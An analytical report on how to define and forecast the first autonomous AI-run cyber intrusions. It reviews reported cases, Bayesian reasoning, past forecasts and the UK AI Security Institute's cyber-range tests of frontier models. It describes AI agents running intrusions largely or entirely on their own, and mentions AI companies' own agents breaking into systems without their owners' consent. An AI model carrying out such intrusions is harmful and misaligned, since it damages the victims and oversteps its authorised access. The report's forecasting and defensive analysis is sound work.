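# Leading indicators for the first autonomous AI cyber operations in the wild

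## What counts as an autonomous cyber operation and what makes a good indicator

An autonomous cyber operation is an intrusion into a real computer system in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system chooses and carries out the steps without a person approving each one. It happens in the wild when it hits systems whose owners did not consent, outside any test. The AI system is usually an agent, which is a language model that acts repeatedly through software tools and uses the results to decide its next action. An attacker can run several agents through an attack framework, which is software that connects one or more models to hacking tools and manages their work. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, writing in *The Cyber Defense Review*, point out that autonomy in cyberspace includes more than agents built on language models, although these now predominate.

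Programs that attack computers by themselves have existed since the 1980s, but skilled intrusions have depended on human operators, whose limited supply has restricted how many intrusions an attacker could run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey of research on general-purpose AI, full automation would remove that bottleneck and could let attackers work at much greater scale. Defenders would like to know that this has begun before victims and security firms publish their accounts, which can take months. For that they need leading indicators, which are signals that appear before an event and raise an informed observer's estimate of its probability. Which signals qualify depends on how the event is defined, and the security industry has not agreed on a definition. Between November 2025 and November 2026, companies announced at least four different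 "first" autonomous attacks.

### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking in is only one part of an intrusion. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, draws on attacks that the defence contractor Lockheed Martin had seen up to 2010 and describes seven stages, called the intrusion kill chain. In the first stage, reconnaissance, the attacker picks targets and gathers facts about them, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference proceedings. The next three stages are how the attacker gets in. The attacker prepares malicious code, delivers it (in an email attachment, say) and gets it to run, either through a software flaw or by tricking a user. In the fifth and sixth stages, the attacker installs a hidden way back in and opens a channel for sending instructions. The last stage is theft or damage, often after the attacker has moved from the first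 machine to others that hold something of value.

MITRE, the American non-profit organisation behind a widely used catalogue of attack methods, divides the sequence more finely, into 14 tactics. It has separate tactics for moving inside the network, stealing passwords and gaining higher permissions. Another covers work done before the attacker touches the victim, which Palo Alto Networks, a security company, describes as establishing resources to support operations.

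Hutchins and colleagues stress that every stage must succeed before the attacker reaches the goal, so one working defence at any stage stops the attack. An AI agent that scans well but loses its place halfway through therefore never gets to the theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists failures of this kind: systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and made simple errors they could not recover from without a person. The stages also differ in how long they take. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis from an AI policy think tank, notes that human operators spend hours or days on them and that some slow a campaign down much more than others. A model that speeds up one slow stage can therefore make attacks faster without making them autonomous.

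Attackers often get in through a software flaw, and the age of the flaw matters. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has issued a fix. A known flaw, or n-day, is one already disclosed, usually with a fix available. Known flaws stay useful to attackers because many owners are slow to install fixes. The JADEPUFFER ransomware attack of July 2026 began with a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026).

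When a software maker releases a fix, anyone can compare the code before and after it, and the changed lines show where the flaw was. An attacker who works quickly can then target machines that don't yet have the fix. This used to take an expert's time, but *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that does it continuously and without a person. Attacks made this way exploit known flaws, so a count of zero-days would miss them.

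### Four degrees of AI involvement

Journalists and security vendors use "AI attack" for at least four things. In the mildest, a model helps a person, for example by wording a deceptive email or repairing some code, and the person decides what to do with the result. For years the phrase mostly meant this, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). This still describes most reported cases. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced a public tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), which by November 17 listed 289 reported attacks since 2023. AI assisted a human in 197 of them, was semi-autonomous in 67, and ran on its own in 25.

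Some malware, once on a victim's device, sends a language model a description of what it finds and receives commands back. TechNadu's *Google Detects First Potentially AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* gives the example of PROMPTSPY, an Android program that the security company ESET identified and that generates its commands this way without supervision. The model has real freedom in choosing these commands, but only after the malware is on the device, so it has not chosen and carried out an intrusion.

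A supervised agent performs most of the steps, and a person approves or rejects a few of them. The best-known example is the espionage campaign run through Anthropic's Claude Code in September 2025. Anthropic says AI did 80–90% of the work, and IAPS calls the agent semi-autonomous.

An unsupervised agent goes from target to result on its own. The cloud security firm Sysdig described JADEPUFFER this way, calling it "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model" (quoted in Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER*). A person presumably launched it, since according to Mishcon de Reya's summary the agent acted autonomously "after initial deployment".

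The main difficulty in defining an autonomous operation is deciding when an agent counts as unsupervised. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on how much freedom to give AI in software security, distinguishes a person who approves each action (in the loop) from one who sets limits beforehand and watches (on the loop). It attributes most disputes about "human oversight" to confusion between the two. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) applies a stricter test, under which a person who could veto the system at any point is in the loop, even if the review comes later. Its example is XBOW, a commercial hacking system. XBOW's makers advertised that it "requires no human input", but their staff checked its 1,060 reports before sending them to HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding flaws.

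That standard fits attackers less well than it fits a product that customers rely on. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network and copies the records, the break-in is no less autonomous because a criminal looks through the files the next morning. The relevant veto is over the steps of the intrusion. Mayoral-Vilches also reserves full autonomy for a system that handles all security tasks in all conditions, including repairs, which is more than an attacker needs. The definition of an autonomous cyber operation given at the start requires only that no person approves each step, so it covers an agent that a person supervises at a few decision points as well as one that runs alone. Only an unsupervised agent fits stronger descriptions such as "end to end" and "fully automated".

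An ordinary worm seems to satisfy them too. The Morris worm of November 1988 reached roughly a tenth of the computers then on the internet within a day, and nobody approved its moves or steered it from machine to machine. But it belongs to a different class because its author had fixed all its rules in advance. Mayoral-Vilches defines automation as carrying out predefined tasks, and autonomy as adapting to situations that the designers never programmed. Google's threat researchers, quoted by Gizmodo in September 2026, make much the same distinction between traditional scripts and systems "capable of reasoning through complex tasks".

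Automatic and autonomous operations can look alike in practice. ZeroFox's *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026) describes a criminal toolkit from June 2026 that collects the results of finished tasks, selects its next action from a predefined set and sends out more work. Reportedly no language model does the reasoning, so the toolkit is automatic in the way a worm is. The criminal built parts of it with an AI code editor, which makes this a case of a person taking help from a model. Victims have a harder time telling the difference, because their logs record what happened on the network but not whether a model, a script or a person chose it. Investigators look for signs of adaptation, such as a failed step that is retried in altered form. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* mentions this behaviour in JADEPUFFER. It is suggestive, but a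 careful programmer can also write retries into a script, so recovered prompts or a model developer's own records are much stronger evidence.

### What decides which operation was first

In November 2025, Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* reported that Anthropic had uncovered what it said was the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack. Three months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited the same disclosure but concluded that nobody had yet reported an end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system in the real world. The two accounts differed over whether an attack counts as autonomous if humans make a few of the decisions.

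In July 2026, Sysdig announced the first documented case of ransomware run by an agent. In August, the Israeli security firm Dream disclosed a campaign against Taiwanese government systems, reportedly the first fully autonomous attack on a government. On November 16, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack run by AI without a human in the loop at any stage. Google's claim may be compatible with the two earlier ones, even though it seems to contradict them. Google also spoke of automating "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", whereas JADEPUFFER entered through a flaw that others had already documented. Google's case could therefore be the first in which AI also found the flaw, even if earlier attacks ran without humans after that point.

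Several other choices in the definition affect the date of the first autonomous operation, including whether the AI must pick its own target. Sysdig wrote that JADEPUFFER eventually reached "the intended target", which suggests that somebody had picked it. If the AI must select its own victim, a government that directs an agent at a foreign ministry has not conducted an autonomous operation, even if it does nothing afterwards. The definition avoids this odd result because it depends only on who chooses and carries out the steps.

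The definition also depends on whether an operation must succeed. The word "attack" covers attempts, and *AI Hacking Incidents* counts some, including efforts in 2024 to deceive staff at the software companies LastPass and Wiz with cloned voices of their chief executives. An "intrusion" requires that the attacker at least got in. Counting attempts would put the first autonomous operation earlier, but on much poorer evidence, because attempts are easy to make. After the makers of the PHP programming language fixed two flaws on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work.

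An autonomous intrusion counts even if nobody intended it, because the definition depends on whether the system's owner consented. Requiring intent would exclude the break-ins that OpenAI's agents committed in summer 2026, which are among the autonomous hacks by AI companies' own systems covered in ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026). Unintended intrusions tell an observer less about what criminals and governments are doing, so it is sensible to record the date of the first deliberate operation separately.

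A campaign can have a single victim, although the word suggests many. MITRE applies it to any grouping of intrusion activity over a specific period with common targets and objectives. Its list includes the Maroochy breach of 2000, in which one person with stolen equipment released 800,000 litres of sewage into an Australian community. The definition has more effect on counting, because an agent that breaks into thirty companies in a week may be recorded as one operation or as thirty.

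Finally, operations do not become public in the order they occur. Taiwan's digital ministry told reporters that its monitoring units had noticed the activity in July, while Dream's disclosure came in August. The disclosure delay, the time between an attack and the first public report of it, varies from case to case, so Sysdig's wording, "first documented", is a safer claim than "first".

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

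Once the event is defined, indicators fall into three types according to when they appear. A leading indicator appears before the event. A laboratory test in which a model completes a whole intrusion is a candidate because it shows that the ability exists. A coincident indicator appears during the event, such as a developer noticing that a customer's account is being used to direct a model against strangers' networks. A lagging indicator appears after the event. Most threat-intelligence reports, in which companies and agencies publish descriptions of malicious activity they have observed, are lagging indicators, as are annual incident counts.

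Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the event it is meant to predict. A report on the first autonomous operation lags that operation but may lead a wave of imitators. Security staff use "indicator" differently, to mean the traces of an intrusion. Hutchins and colleagues define it as any piece of information that objectively describes an intrusion, such as a network address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. These traces help catch an attacker who reuses tools, but most exist only because an intrusion has already begun.

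The obvious test of an indicator is its lead time, or how long before the event somebody can see it. The stages of an intrusion give a rough scale. A defender who notices suspicious reconnaissance may have time to respond, but one who first notices the theft can assume, as Hutchins and colleagues point out, that all the earlier stages have already succeeded. Lead time for a whole class of attacks is better measured in months, and a signal that appears early may still give no warning if it reaches the public late.

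The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a signal is if the event is happening than if it is not. Fluent phishing emails have a low ratio because they are common even without autonomous operations, since people write them with advice from models. A set of recovered prompts in which an agent plans its own next move inside a compromised network has a very high ratio, since it is hard to explain otherwise. The ratio also depends on the exact hypothesis. Evidence of a supervised agent strongly supports "AI is carrying out most of the steps" but gives much weaker support to "AI is working alone".

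An indicator's usefulness also depends on who can observe it. Victims see traffic on their own networks, and a model's developer may see the instructions customers send it, but few organisations see both. Google comes close. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on break-ins that the company's Mandiant unit investigates, on its Gemini models and on the group's own research. But developers can't see how attackers use open-weight models, which anybody can download and run on their own computers. The system in Google's November report combined leading commercial models with locally hosted ones, so a single developer would have seen only part of it.

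The last test is how easily someone can fake or inflate the signal. Attackers boast, and they can plant misleading traces in their code. Security firms sell protection against the threats they announce, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate and others a reason to ask for logs. Counts can also grow because more people are looking. *AI Hacking Incidents* warns that its totals show "what got noticed and written up", and it grades the evidence for each entry as confirmed (146), strong (110) or suspected (33). The suspected grade includes cases that rest on an attacker's own claim.

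### Updating on a signal

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for combining a signal with what an observer believed before. It is simplest in odds:

*odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio*

Suppose an analyst puts the probability that autonomous operations are under way at 10%, which is odds of 1:9. This starting estimate, the prior, should come from the base rate, which is how often such things happen in general. If a signal then appears that is four times as likely when operations are under way as when they are not, the odds become 4:9, and the probability rises to 4/13, or about 31%.

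Many people find that low for such a strong-sounding signal. Imagine 1,000 situations like the analyst's, with operations under way in 100 of them. The signal appears in, say, 80% of those 100, or 80 cases, and in 20% of the other 900, or 180 cases. Of the 260 alarms, 80 are genuine. The signal triples the probability that an operation is under way, but most alarms are still false because operations were rare to start with.

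A ratio of four can also come from a signal that appears in 4% of the situations with operations and 1% of those without. Seeing this signal also raises the analyst's probability from 10% to 31%, but its absence lowers the probability only to 9.7%, compared with under 3% when the signal with rates of 80% and 20% fails to appear. Public reports of autonomous attacks are probably closer to the rarer signal, because few observers can recognise such an attack, so a month without reports is weak evidence that nothing is happening.

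Errors grow when an analyst treats several reports as separate signals. If a second report also has a ratio of four, multiplying again gives odds of 16:9, or 64%. This is correct only if the two reports are independent, meaning that, whether or not operations are under way, one report does not make the other more likely. Reports of the same incident almost never meet that condition. The ratio for the second report should measure how much more probable that report is if the event is real than if it is not, given that the first report already exists. If the second report only repeats the first, it is equally probable either way, so its ratio is one and the probability stays at 31%.

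The coverage of JADEPUFFER shows how easily one source can be mistaken for several. Sysdig published its research, Infosecurity Magazine wrote an article about it, and Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) responded to that article on July 6. Security Affairs quoted Sysdig at length, Mishcon de Reya summarised the findings, and WatchGuard's *Ransomware* entry on the case says that most of what is known comes from Sysdig. An analyst who counted the six publishers as independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of four, would get odds of 4,096:9, or a probability of 99.8%. Only one firm examined the attack, so the evidence supports a probability much nearer 31%.

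A second report can still add evidence. If another firm obtains the victim's logs and checks them itself, it might publish a confirmation 60% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, since it would probably share some of the first firm's methods and assumptions. That confirmation would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, raising the probability from 31% to 40%. Its value also depends on what the second source confirmed. A ministry's report of strange activity on its own network is good evidence of a break-in but much weaker evidence that an AI was running it.

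Two reports of the same incident can seem unrelated when they use different names. MITRE notes that organisations often track similar activity from different vantage points and label it differently. Early industry reporting on the SolarWinds compromise, a Russian espionage operation discovered in December 2020, used five names for the attackers. Of the 289 entries in *AI Hacking Incidents*, 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers, 201 by only one, and 31 are known only through an incident database.

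## How earlier forecasts of new attack techniques fared

Earlier techniques that researchers predicted or demonstrated before attackers used them are a starting point for setting a prior on AI-run intrusions. Attackers began using some within two years and hardly used others. The forecasts are hard to score because few forecasters said what would prove them right.

### Fast worms and Slammer

On July 19, 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a simple equation to its spread and then worked out how fast a better-designed worm could go. The equation is

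*da/dt = Ka(1 − a)*

where *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected and *t* is the time in hours. *K* is the number of new victims that each infected machine finds per hour at the start, when nearly every vulnerable machine is still clean. The factor (1 − *a*) slows the growth later on, because a worm that picks addresses at random keeps hitting machines it already has. The solution is an S-shaped curve that epidemiologists also use for diseases:

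*a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))*

Here *T* is when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. With *K* at about 1.8 per hour, the curve matched the Code Red traffic recorded at one site reasonably well, even though the model ignored patching and treated all infected machines as equally fast.

Infecting the first 10,000 or so machines takes most of the time in such an outbreak. Staniford and colleagues therefore proposed that an attacker could list likely targets beforehand, and that copies of the worm could divide up the remaining addresses to avoid duplicating work. They simulated a worm that combined these ideas with faster scanning, and it infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in roughly 15 minutes. They called it a Warhol worm, after the artist's fifteen minutes of fame. A "flash worm", which would start with a nearly complete list of targets, could finish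 in under 30 seconds. Staniford (2001) had already given a rough date for the threat in *Flash Worms*, a mailing-list message of August 16 that described what was likely to arrive "in the next year or two".

The Slammer worm appeared seventeen months after that message, on January 25, 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 (±1) seconds. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and estimated that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In a column that February, Bradner (2003) recalled that the 2002 paper had met some scepticism and judged its authors "more than vindicated".

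The equation can be checked against these measurements. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that *K* is ln 2 / 8.5, or about 0.0815 new victims per second for each infected machine. If the worm starts on one machine out of 75,000, the time it needs to reach 90% of them is

*t = [ln(0.9/0.1) + ln(74,999)] / K = (2.20 + 11.23) / 0.0815 ≈ 165 seconds*

The doubling time is uncertain by one second, which puts the idealised estimate between about 145 and 184 seconds. The real worm may have taken as long as ten minutes, so the estimate could be too short by a factor of 3.6.

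The gap arose because *K* did not stay constant. The model fitted extremely well until network capacity limited how fast Slammer could send probes. Each copy sent them as fast as its connection allowed, so the copies were soon competing for the same bandwidth, and some networks failed under the load. Moore and colleagues estimated that an average copy sent about 4,000 probes per second early on. At that rate, 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million per second, but the total peaked at a little over 55 million.

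Slammer reached the predicted speed by a different method. It chose addresses at random, and *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the outbreak, reports "No sign of hitlisting", meaning no target list prepared in advance. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the same team's journal article, the worm was fast because it fitted into a single small packet that needed no reply. Code Red had to wait for each target to answer. Staniford and colleagues had mentioned faster scanning only as an obvious improvement and had concentrated on target lists. A defender who had read their paper and watched for attackers compiling such lists would have had no warning of Slammer. The more useful signal was already public: Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw months earlier, and tens of thousands of machines still lacked it.

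The forecasters were also right that people would not be able to react in time, which was the consequence they cared about most. Many sites began filtering out the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine.

Later forecasts from the same researchers were less accurate. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) judged the 30-second estimate far too cautious and calculated that a flash version of Slammer could reach 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. No publicly known worm has come close. *Inside the Slammer Worm* had advised readers to regard fast worms as "standard tools in an attacker's arsenal". Large worms continued to appear, including WannaCry in 2017, but most intrusions since then have not used one. Slammer carried no malicious payload, brought its author no obvious profit, and alerted network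 staff worldwide within minutes. Criminals who want to steal from a machine or rent it out prefer to keep its owner unaware.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers at Google, several universities and other companies disclosed two flaws in the design of computer processors, which they named Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the processor's fast memory. A malicious program can detect those traces by timing certain operations and use them to reconstruct data it has no permission to read, such as another program's passwords. The flaws affected most of the computers and phones then in use, and working demonstrations were public almost at once.

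No large criminal or state campaign built on either flaw has become public, despite what looked like the start of a wave of attacks. Within about a month, antivirus testers had collected more than a hundred samples of code that used the flaws, but most seem to have been copies or variants of the researchers' own test programs.

The likely reason is that attackers had easier ways to get the same things. To use Spectre or Meltdown, an attacker must already have a program running on the victim's machine. An attacker with that access can often copy the saved passwords or use an ordinary software flaw to take full control. Spectre and Meltdown do not give full control because they only read memory, and they can be slow. A demonstration that Google published in March 2021 extracted about one kilobyte per second through a web browser, and at that speed a gigabyte takes more than eleven days. The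 attack code must also be tuned to the processor. The attacks would have been most useful on cloud servers, where customers can legitimately run programs on the same machine as strangers, but the large cloud companies had early notice and were among the first to install protections.

An intelligence agency could have used this kind of spying against a few valuable targets without anyone noticing, because it leaves little trace in ordinary logs. The lack of known attacks is much better evidence against widespread use, since thousands of attackers would have made mistakes that somebody caught.

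### The share of published flaws that attackers use

Slammer and Spectre are a poor sample because they are famous. Better numbers come from the research behind the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free public service that estimates every day how likely attackers are to use each published flaw in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) covers the 192,035 flaws published up to the end of 2022 and reports signs that attackers tried to exploit 12,243 of them, or 6.4%, between July 2016 and December 2022.

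The share has changed little since. Cyentia Institute, the research firm that built the EPSS model, counted 13,807 exploited flaws out of 237,687 (5.8%) in *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024). Mertens (2026), in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, gave a range of about 5–7% this April. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) cites a figure of 2% from earlier work. A forecaster who uses 6% as a prior starts with about three times the odds of one who uses 2%.

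Part of the difficulty is what "exploited" means in these data. EPSS gets its evidence from decoys and intrusion sensors, most of which recognise attacks by matching them to known patterns. The sensors record failed attempts as well as successful ones, and miss attacks that nobody has written a pattern for. When Cyentia compared the EPSS data with the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used, 412 of the 1,117 flaws on the list were missing from the EPSS data.

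A published flaw is also a weaker starting point than a demonstrated attack, because for many flaws nobody has publicly shown how to use them. Jacobs and colleagues found public attack code for 24,133 flaws. Even if these included all 12,243 exploited flaws, only 51% of the flaws with public code would have had recorded use in six and a half years. The true share is lower, since attackers also use flaws for which no code is public. Still, a demonstration is probably much better evidence of coming attacks than a flaw's publication alone.

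The longer a flaw goes without a recorded attack, the less likely it is ever to be exploited. According to Cyentia, 40% of exploited flaws had their first recorded attack within a month of publication and 70% within a year. Suppose a new flaw has a 6% chance of ever being exploited and a year passes without a recorded attack. Only 30% of exploited flaws go that long without one, so the chance falls to 0.06 × 0.30 / (0.06 × 0.30 + 0.94), or about 1.9%.

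A lack of reported attacks is much weaker evidence that an AI capability will go unused than that a software flaw will. A flaw loses value to attackers as owners install the fix, whereas AI models keep getting cheaper and better, so a method that was useless to criminals in one year can be worthwhile three years later. The 6% figure also describes individual flaws, while "intrusion by an AI agent" covers a whole class of methods, and a forecast of such attacks would come true if criminals used any one of them. The figure is best read as a warning against assuming that any technique that has been demonstrated will soon be in use.

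Attackers can also use a technique without many defenders seeing it. Cyentia found that half of all exploited flaws never showed up at more than 0.02% of the organisations it had data on, roughly one in 4,600, and fewer than 5% showed up at more than one in ten. If the first autonomous operations reached similarly few organisations, most defenders would not see them.

### Dated forecasts of AI attacks

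*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early forecast. The 26 authors considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so the forecast ran to February 2023. They described AI that would choose targets, avoid detection and respond creatively to the target's actions, working "autonomously or in concert with humans". They gave no probability and warned that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts".

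When Brundage and colleagues wrote, nobody had publicly documented an AI-based attack. But the American defence research agency DARPA had demonstrated at its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge that programs could attack one another while defending themselves. The winning program later did badly against human experts, but Brundage and colleagues expected rapid improvement.

The forecasters were right about the direction but too early on the date, if their five years were a deadline. The espionage campaign run through Claude Code, in which an agent did most of the work, took place in September 2025, over two and a half years after the window closed. Their reasoning has held up better. They argued that skilled labour limits how many attacks people can run, and that automating some of it would let more attackers strike more targets. They also expected attackers to exploit advances in reinforcement learning,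 in which a program improves by trial and error, for instance by altering malicious files until antivirus software stopped recognising them. As with Slammer, the predicted result came about in a way the forecasters had not emphasised, because the attackers in the reported cases mostly used general-purpose language models that somebody else had trained.

The same report cites a survey at Black Hat, a large security conference, in which 62% of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. That figure is the share of respondents who answered yes, not a probability, and they could have been barely persuaded or completely sure. The question also left "use AI" undefined, so a single deceptive email written with a chatbot would arguably have made the prediction correct.

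The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expresses likelihood more precisely, because British intelligence assessments use a fixed vocabulary for it. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* defines "unlikely" as about 25–35%, "realistic possibility" as about 40% to just under 50%, "highly likely" as about 80–90%, and "almost certain" as about 95% or more.

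On January 24, 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. It also judged more advanced uses "unlikely to be realised before 2025", and this forecast held, since no public report dates an autonomous intrusion before then. The volume forecast is harder to score because it gave no number. The NCSC proposed that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would show that attackers were using AI effectively, but attacks increase for many reasons, so an increase is only weak evidence of this.

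The assessment also included a table forecasting how much AI would help at each stage of an intrusion. The table showed the largest gain in deceiving people, especially for unskilled criminals. It showed minimal help for skilled attackers in moving through a network after the break-in, and none for novices. The largely automated campaign of September 2025, which fell within the two-year period, suggests that the estimate for skilled attackers was too low.

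The most relevant forecast is the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, dated May 7, 2025. The agency judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were "unlikely to 2027" (a probability of 25–35%) and that "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop." Fourteen months later, the security firm Sysdig announced JADEPUFFER, and in November 2026 Google reported an attack that it believes AI ran without human involvement at any stage.

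If Google's case counts, the NCSC put the probability on the wrong side of 50%. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened. At 30% the penalty is 0.49, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. That is a poor score but not a terrible one, since events with a 30% probability should happen three times in ten. The sentence about skilled people fares worse because it gave no probability. The NCSC also warned that "Technical surprise is likely" and judged it almost certain that AI would further shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use. The system in Google's report, which works from newly released fixes, is the sort of tool that would shorten that time.

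Google's forecasts for 2026 changed within weeks in late 2025. On November 4, *Preparing for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, 2025) summarised the company's annual forecast, which expected attackers to move from using AI "as an exception to using it as the norm". The summary did not mention autonomous campaigns. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed the Claude Code espionage. On December 12, *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (deSouza, 2025) quoted Crystal Lister, a security adviser at Google Cloud, who predicted that 2026 would bring "the first sustained, automated campaigns" in which agents find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The same article quoted Bob Mechler, who directs Google Cloud's telecoms business, as saying only that "We may witness the first major AI-driven cybersecurity breach", a forecast that no outcome could have contradicted because it said "may".

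Lister's forecast was specific and, on Google's account, came true about six weeks before its deadline. Both the forecast and the report of the event that fulfilled it came from Google, so confirmation by another company would be useful. Lister and the research firm Forrester both cited the Anthropic disclosure as evidence. Forrester listed "near autonomous attacks from a nation-state" among the threats companies should expect in 2026, but an attack that arguably fitted that description had already happened in September 2025. Forecasts of this kind partly repeat recent news, so an analyst who has already updated on that news should give them little extra weight.

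None of these forecasters wrote resolution criteria, the rules that forecasting platforms such as Metaculus set in advance for what evidence will settle a question. Criteria for the NCSC's forecast would have to define an "advanced" attack and specify whether "to 2027" includes 2027, whose report counts, and whether an attack is still fully automated if a person picks the victim and starts the agent. Read loosely, the forecast failed in July 2026 with JADEPUFFER, which entered through a known flaw, but it may still hold if the criteria require a well-defended target and independent confirmation.

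### Cost, ready-made tools and incentives

Attackers adopt a new technique when it takes less effort than what they already do. They have little need for novelty. In Cyentia's data, 38% of recorded exploitation attempts were aimed at flaws more than ten years old, and only 6% at flaws less than a year old. Slammer could exploit any unpatched server with one small packet, whereas Spectre required expert work on each type of processor and yielded data only slowly.

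An AI agent replaces the attacker's own time, so even one that is clumsier than a skilled person can be worth running if it can work on a thousand targets that no skilled person would bother with. The NCSC's 2024 assessment was cautious largely because it expected advanced uses to require good training data, including high-quality samples of attack code, and experts in both AI and hacking. According to the assessment, few besides the most capable states had all of these. It also described a realistic possibility that these requirements would matter less as better models spread, which is what happened. By September 2025 attackers could use a commercial coding agent, whose developer had already paid for the training. The abilities and prices of ordinary commercial models were therefore a better indicator than signs that attackers were building their own AI.

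Cyentia found that attackers had used a high proportion of the flaws included in ready-made attack tools such as Metasploit, a widely used collection of working exploits, although these tools cover only a small part of all the flaws that attackers use. The proportion is high partly because the people who maintain the tools choose flaws that already interest attackers, but a packaged exploit also removes most of the skill an attack requires. New packages are an attractive leading indicator because anyone can watch for them, and most now appear on the code-sharing site GitHub. Jacobs and colleagues counted 1,591 exploits published there in 2022, compared with 196 on Exploit-DB, an older archive, and 94 in Metasploit. But GitHub is open to all contributors, and most of the code that followed the PHP fixes in October 2026 was useless, so a raw count of new exploits is a much weaker signal than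 one tool that demonstrably works.

Few attackers had a use for fast worms, so the worms did not become routine even though they were cheap and easy to copy. Attackers already have a use for an agent that can carry out extortion or espionage, but spies and extortionists may have different incentives over how much freedom to give it. A spy agency that has spent a year getting into a ministry could lose all that work through one careless command, so it has good reason to have a person approve the important steps. An extortionist who loses a victim can move on to the next. The reported cases fit this pattern only partly. The espionage campaign of September 2025 was supervised, and JADEPUFFER, an extortion operation, reportedly was not. But the campaign against Taiwanese government systems, disclosed a month after JADEPUFFER, was reportedly also fully autonomous.

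## Laboratory tests of AI intrusion and the delay before real use

Laboratory tests can measure the abilities of commercial models before attackers use them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, runs the best-documented tests of whole intrusions. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Anthropic had given the model only to selected partners, so the test date can serve as a starting point for measuring how long attackers in general might take to gain the same ability.

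### AISI's simulated company network

A cyber range is a practice network that experts build with deliberate weaknesses. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

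TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the stages of the attack. The agent starts with reconnaissance and attacks on web applications, then steals passwords and moves from machine to machine. Later it has to take programs apart to learn how they work, exploit a command-and-control system (which sends orders to other machines) and tamper with the process that builds the company's software. Finally, it steals data.

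The agent receives an objective and a foothold on the network, and has to find its own way from there to the objective. Because the agent starts with access, the range does not test how an attacker gets in from outside. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. For American models that are not open-weight, the testers switch off the safeguards that would make a public version refuse the task.

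The score is the average number of steps completed over several attempts. Most steps depend on earlier ones, so an agent that gets stuck at step 12 earns little credit for skills it would have needed at step 20. Later steps also take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that averages 16 steps has done less than half of the work.

### Results from February to July 2026

These are the main published results, each from ten attempts at the 100-million-token limit. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese, are open-weight models.

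| Model | Date | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | 16 steps on average, no complete run |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | announced April 2026 | 22 steps on average, 3 complete runs |
| GPT-5.5 | released April 2026 | 3 complete runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | reported May 2026 | 6 complete runs |
| GLM-5.2 | released June 2026 | 11 steps on average, no complete run |
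| Kimi K3 | released July 2026 | 17 steps on average, 1 complete run |

The Kimi K3 result comes from a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had already finished the range, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

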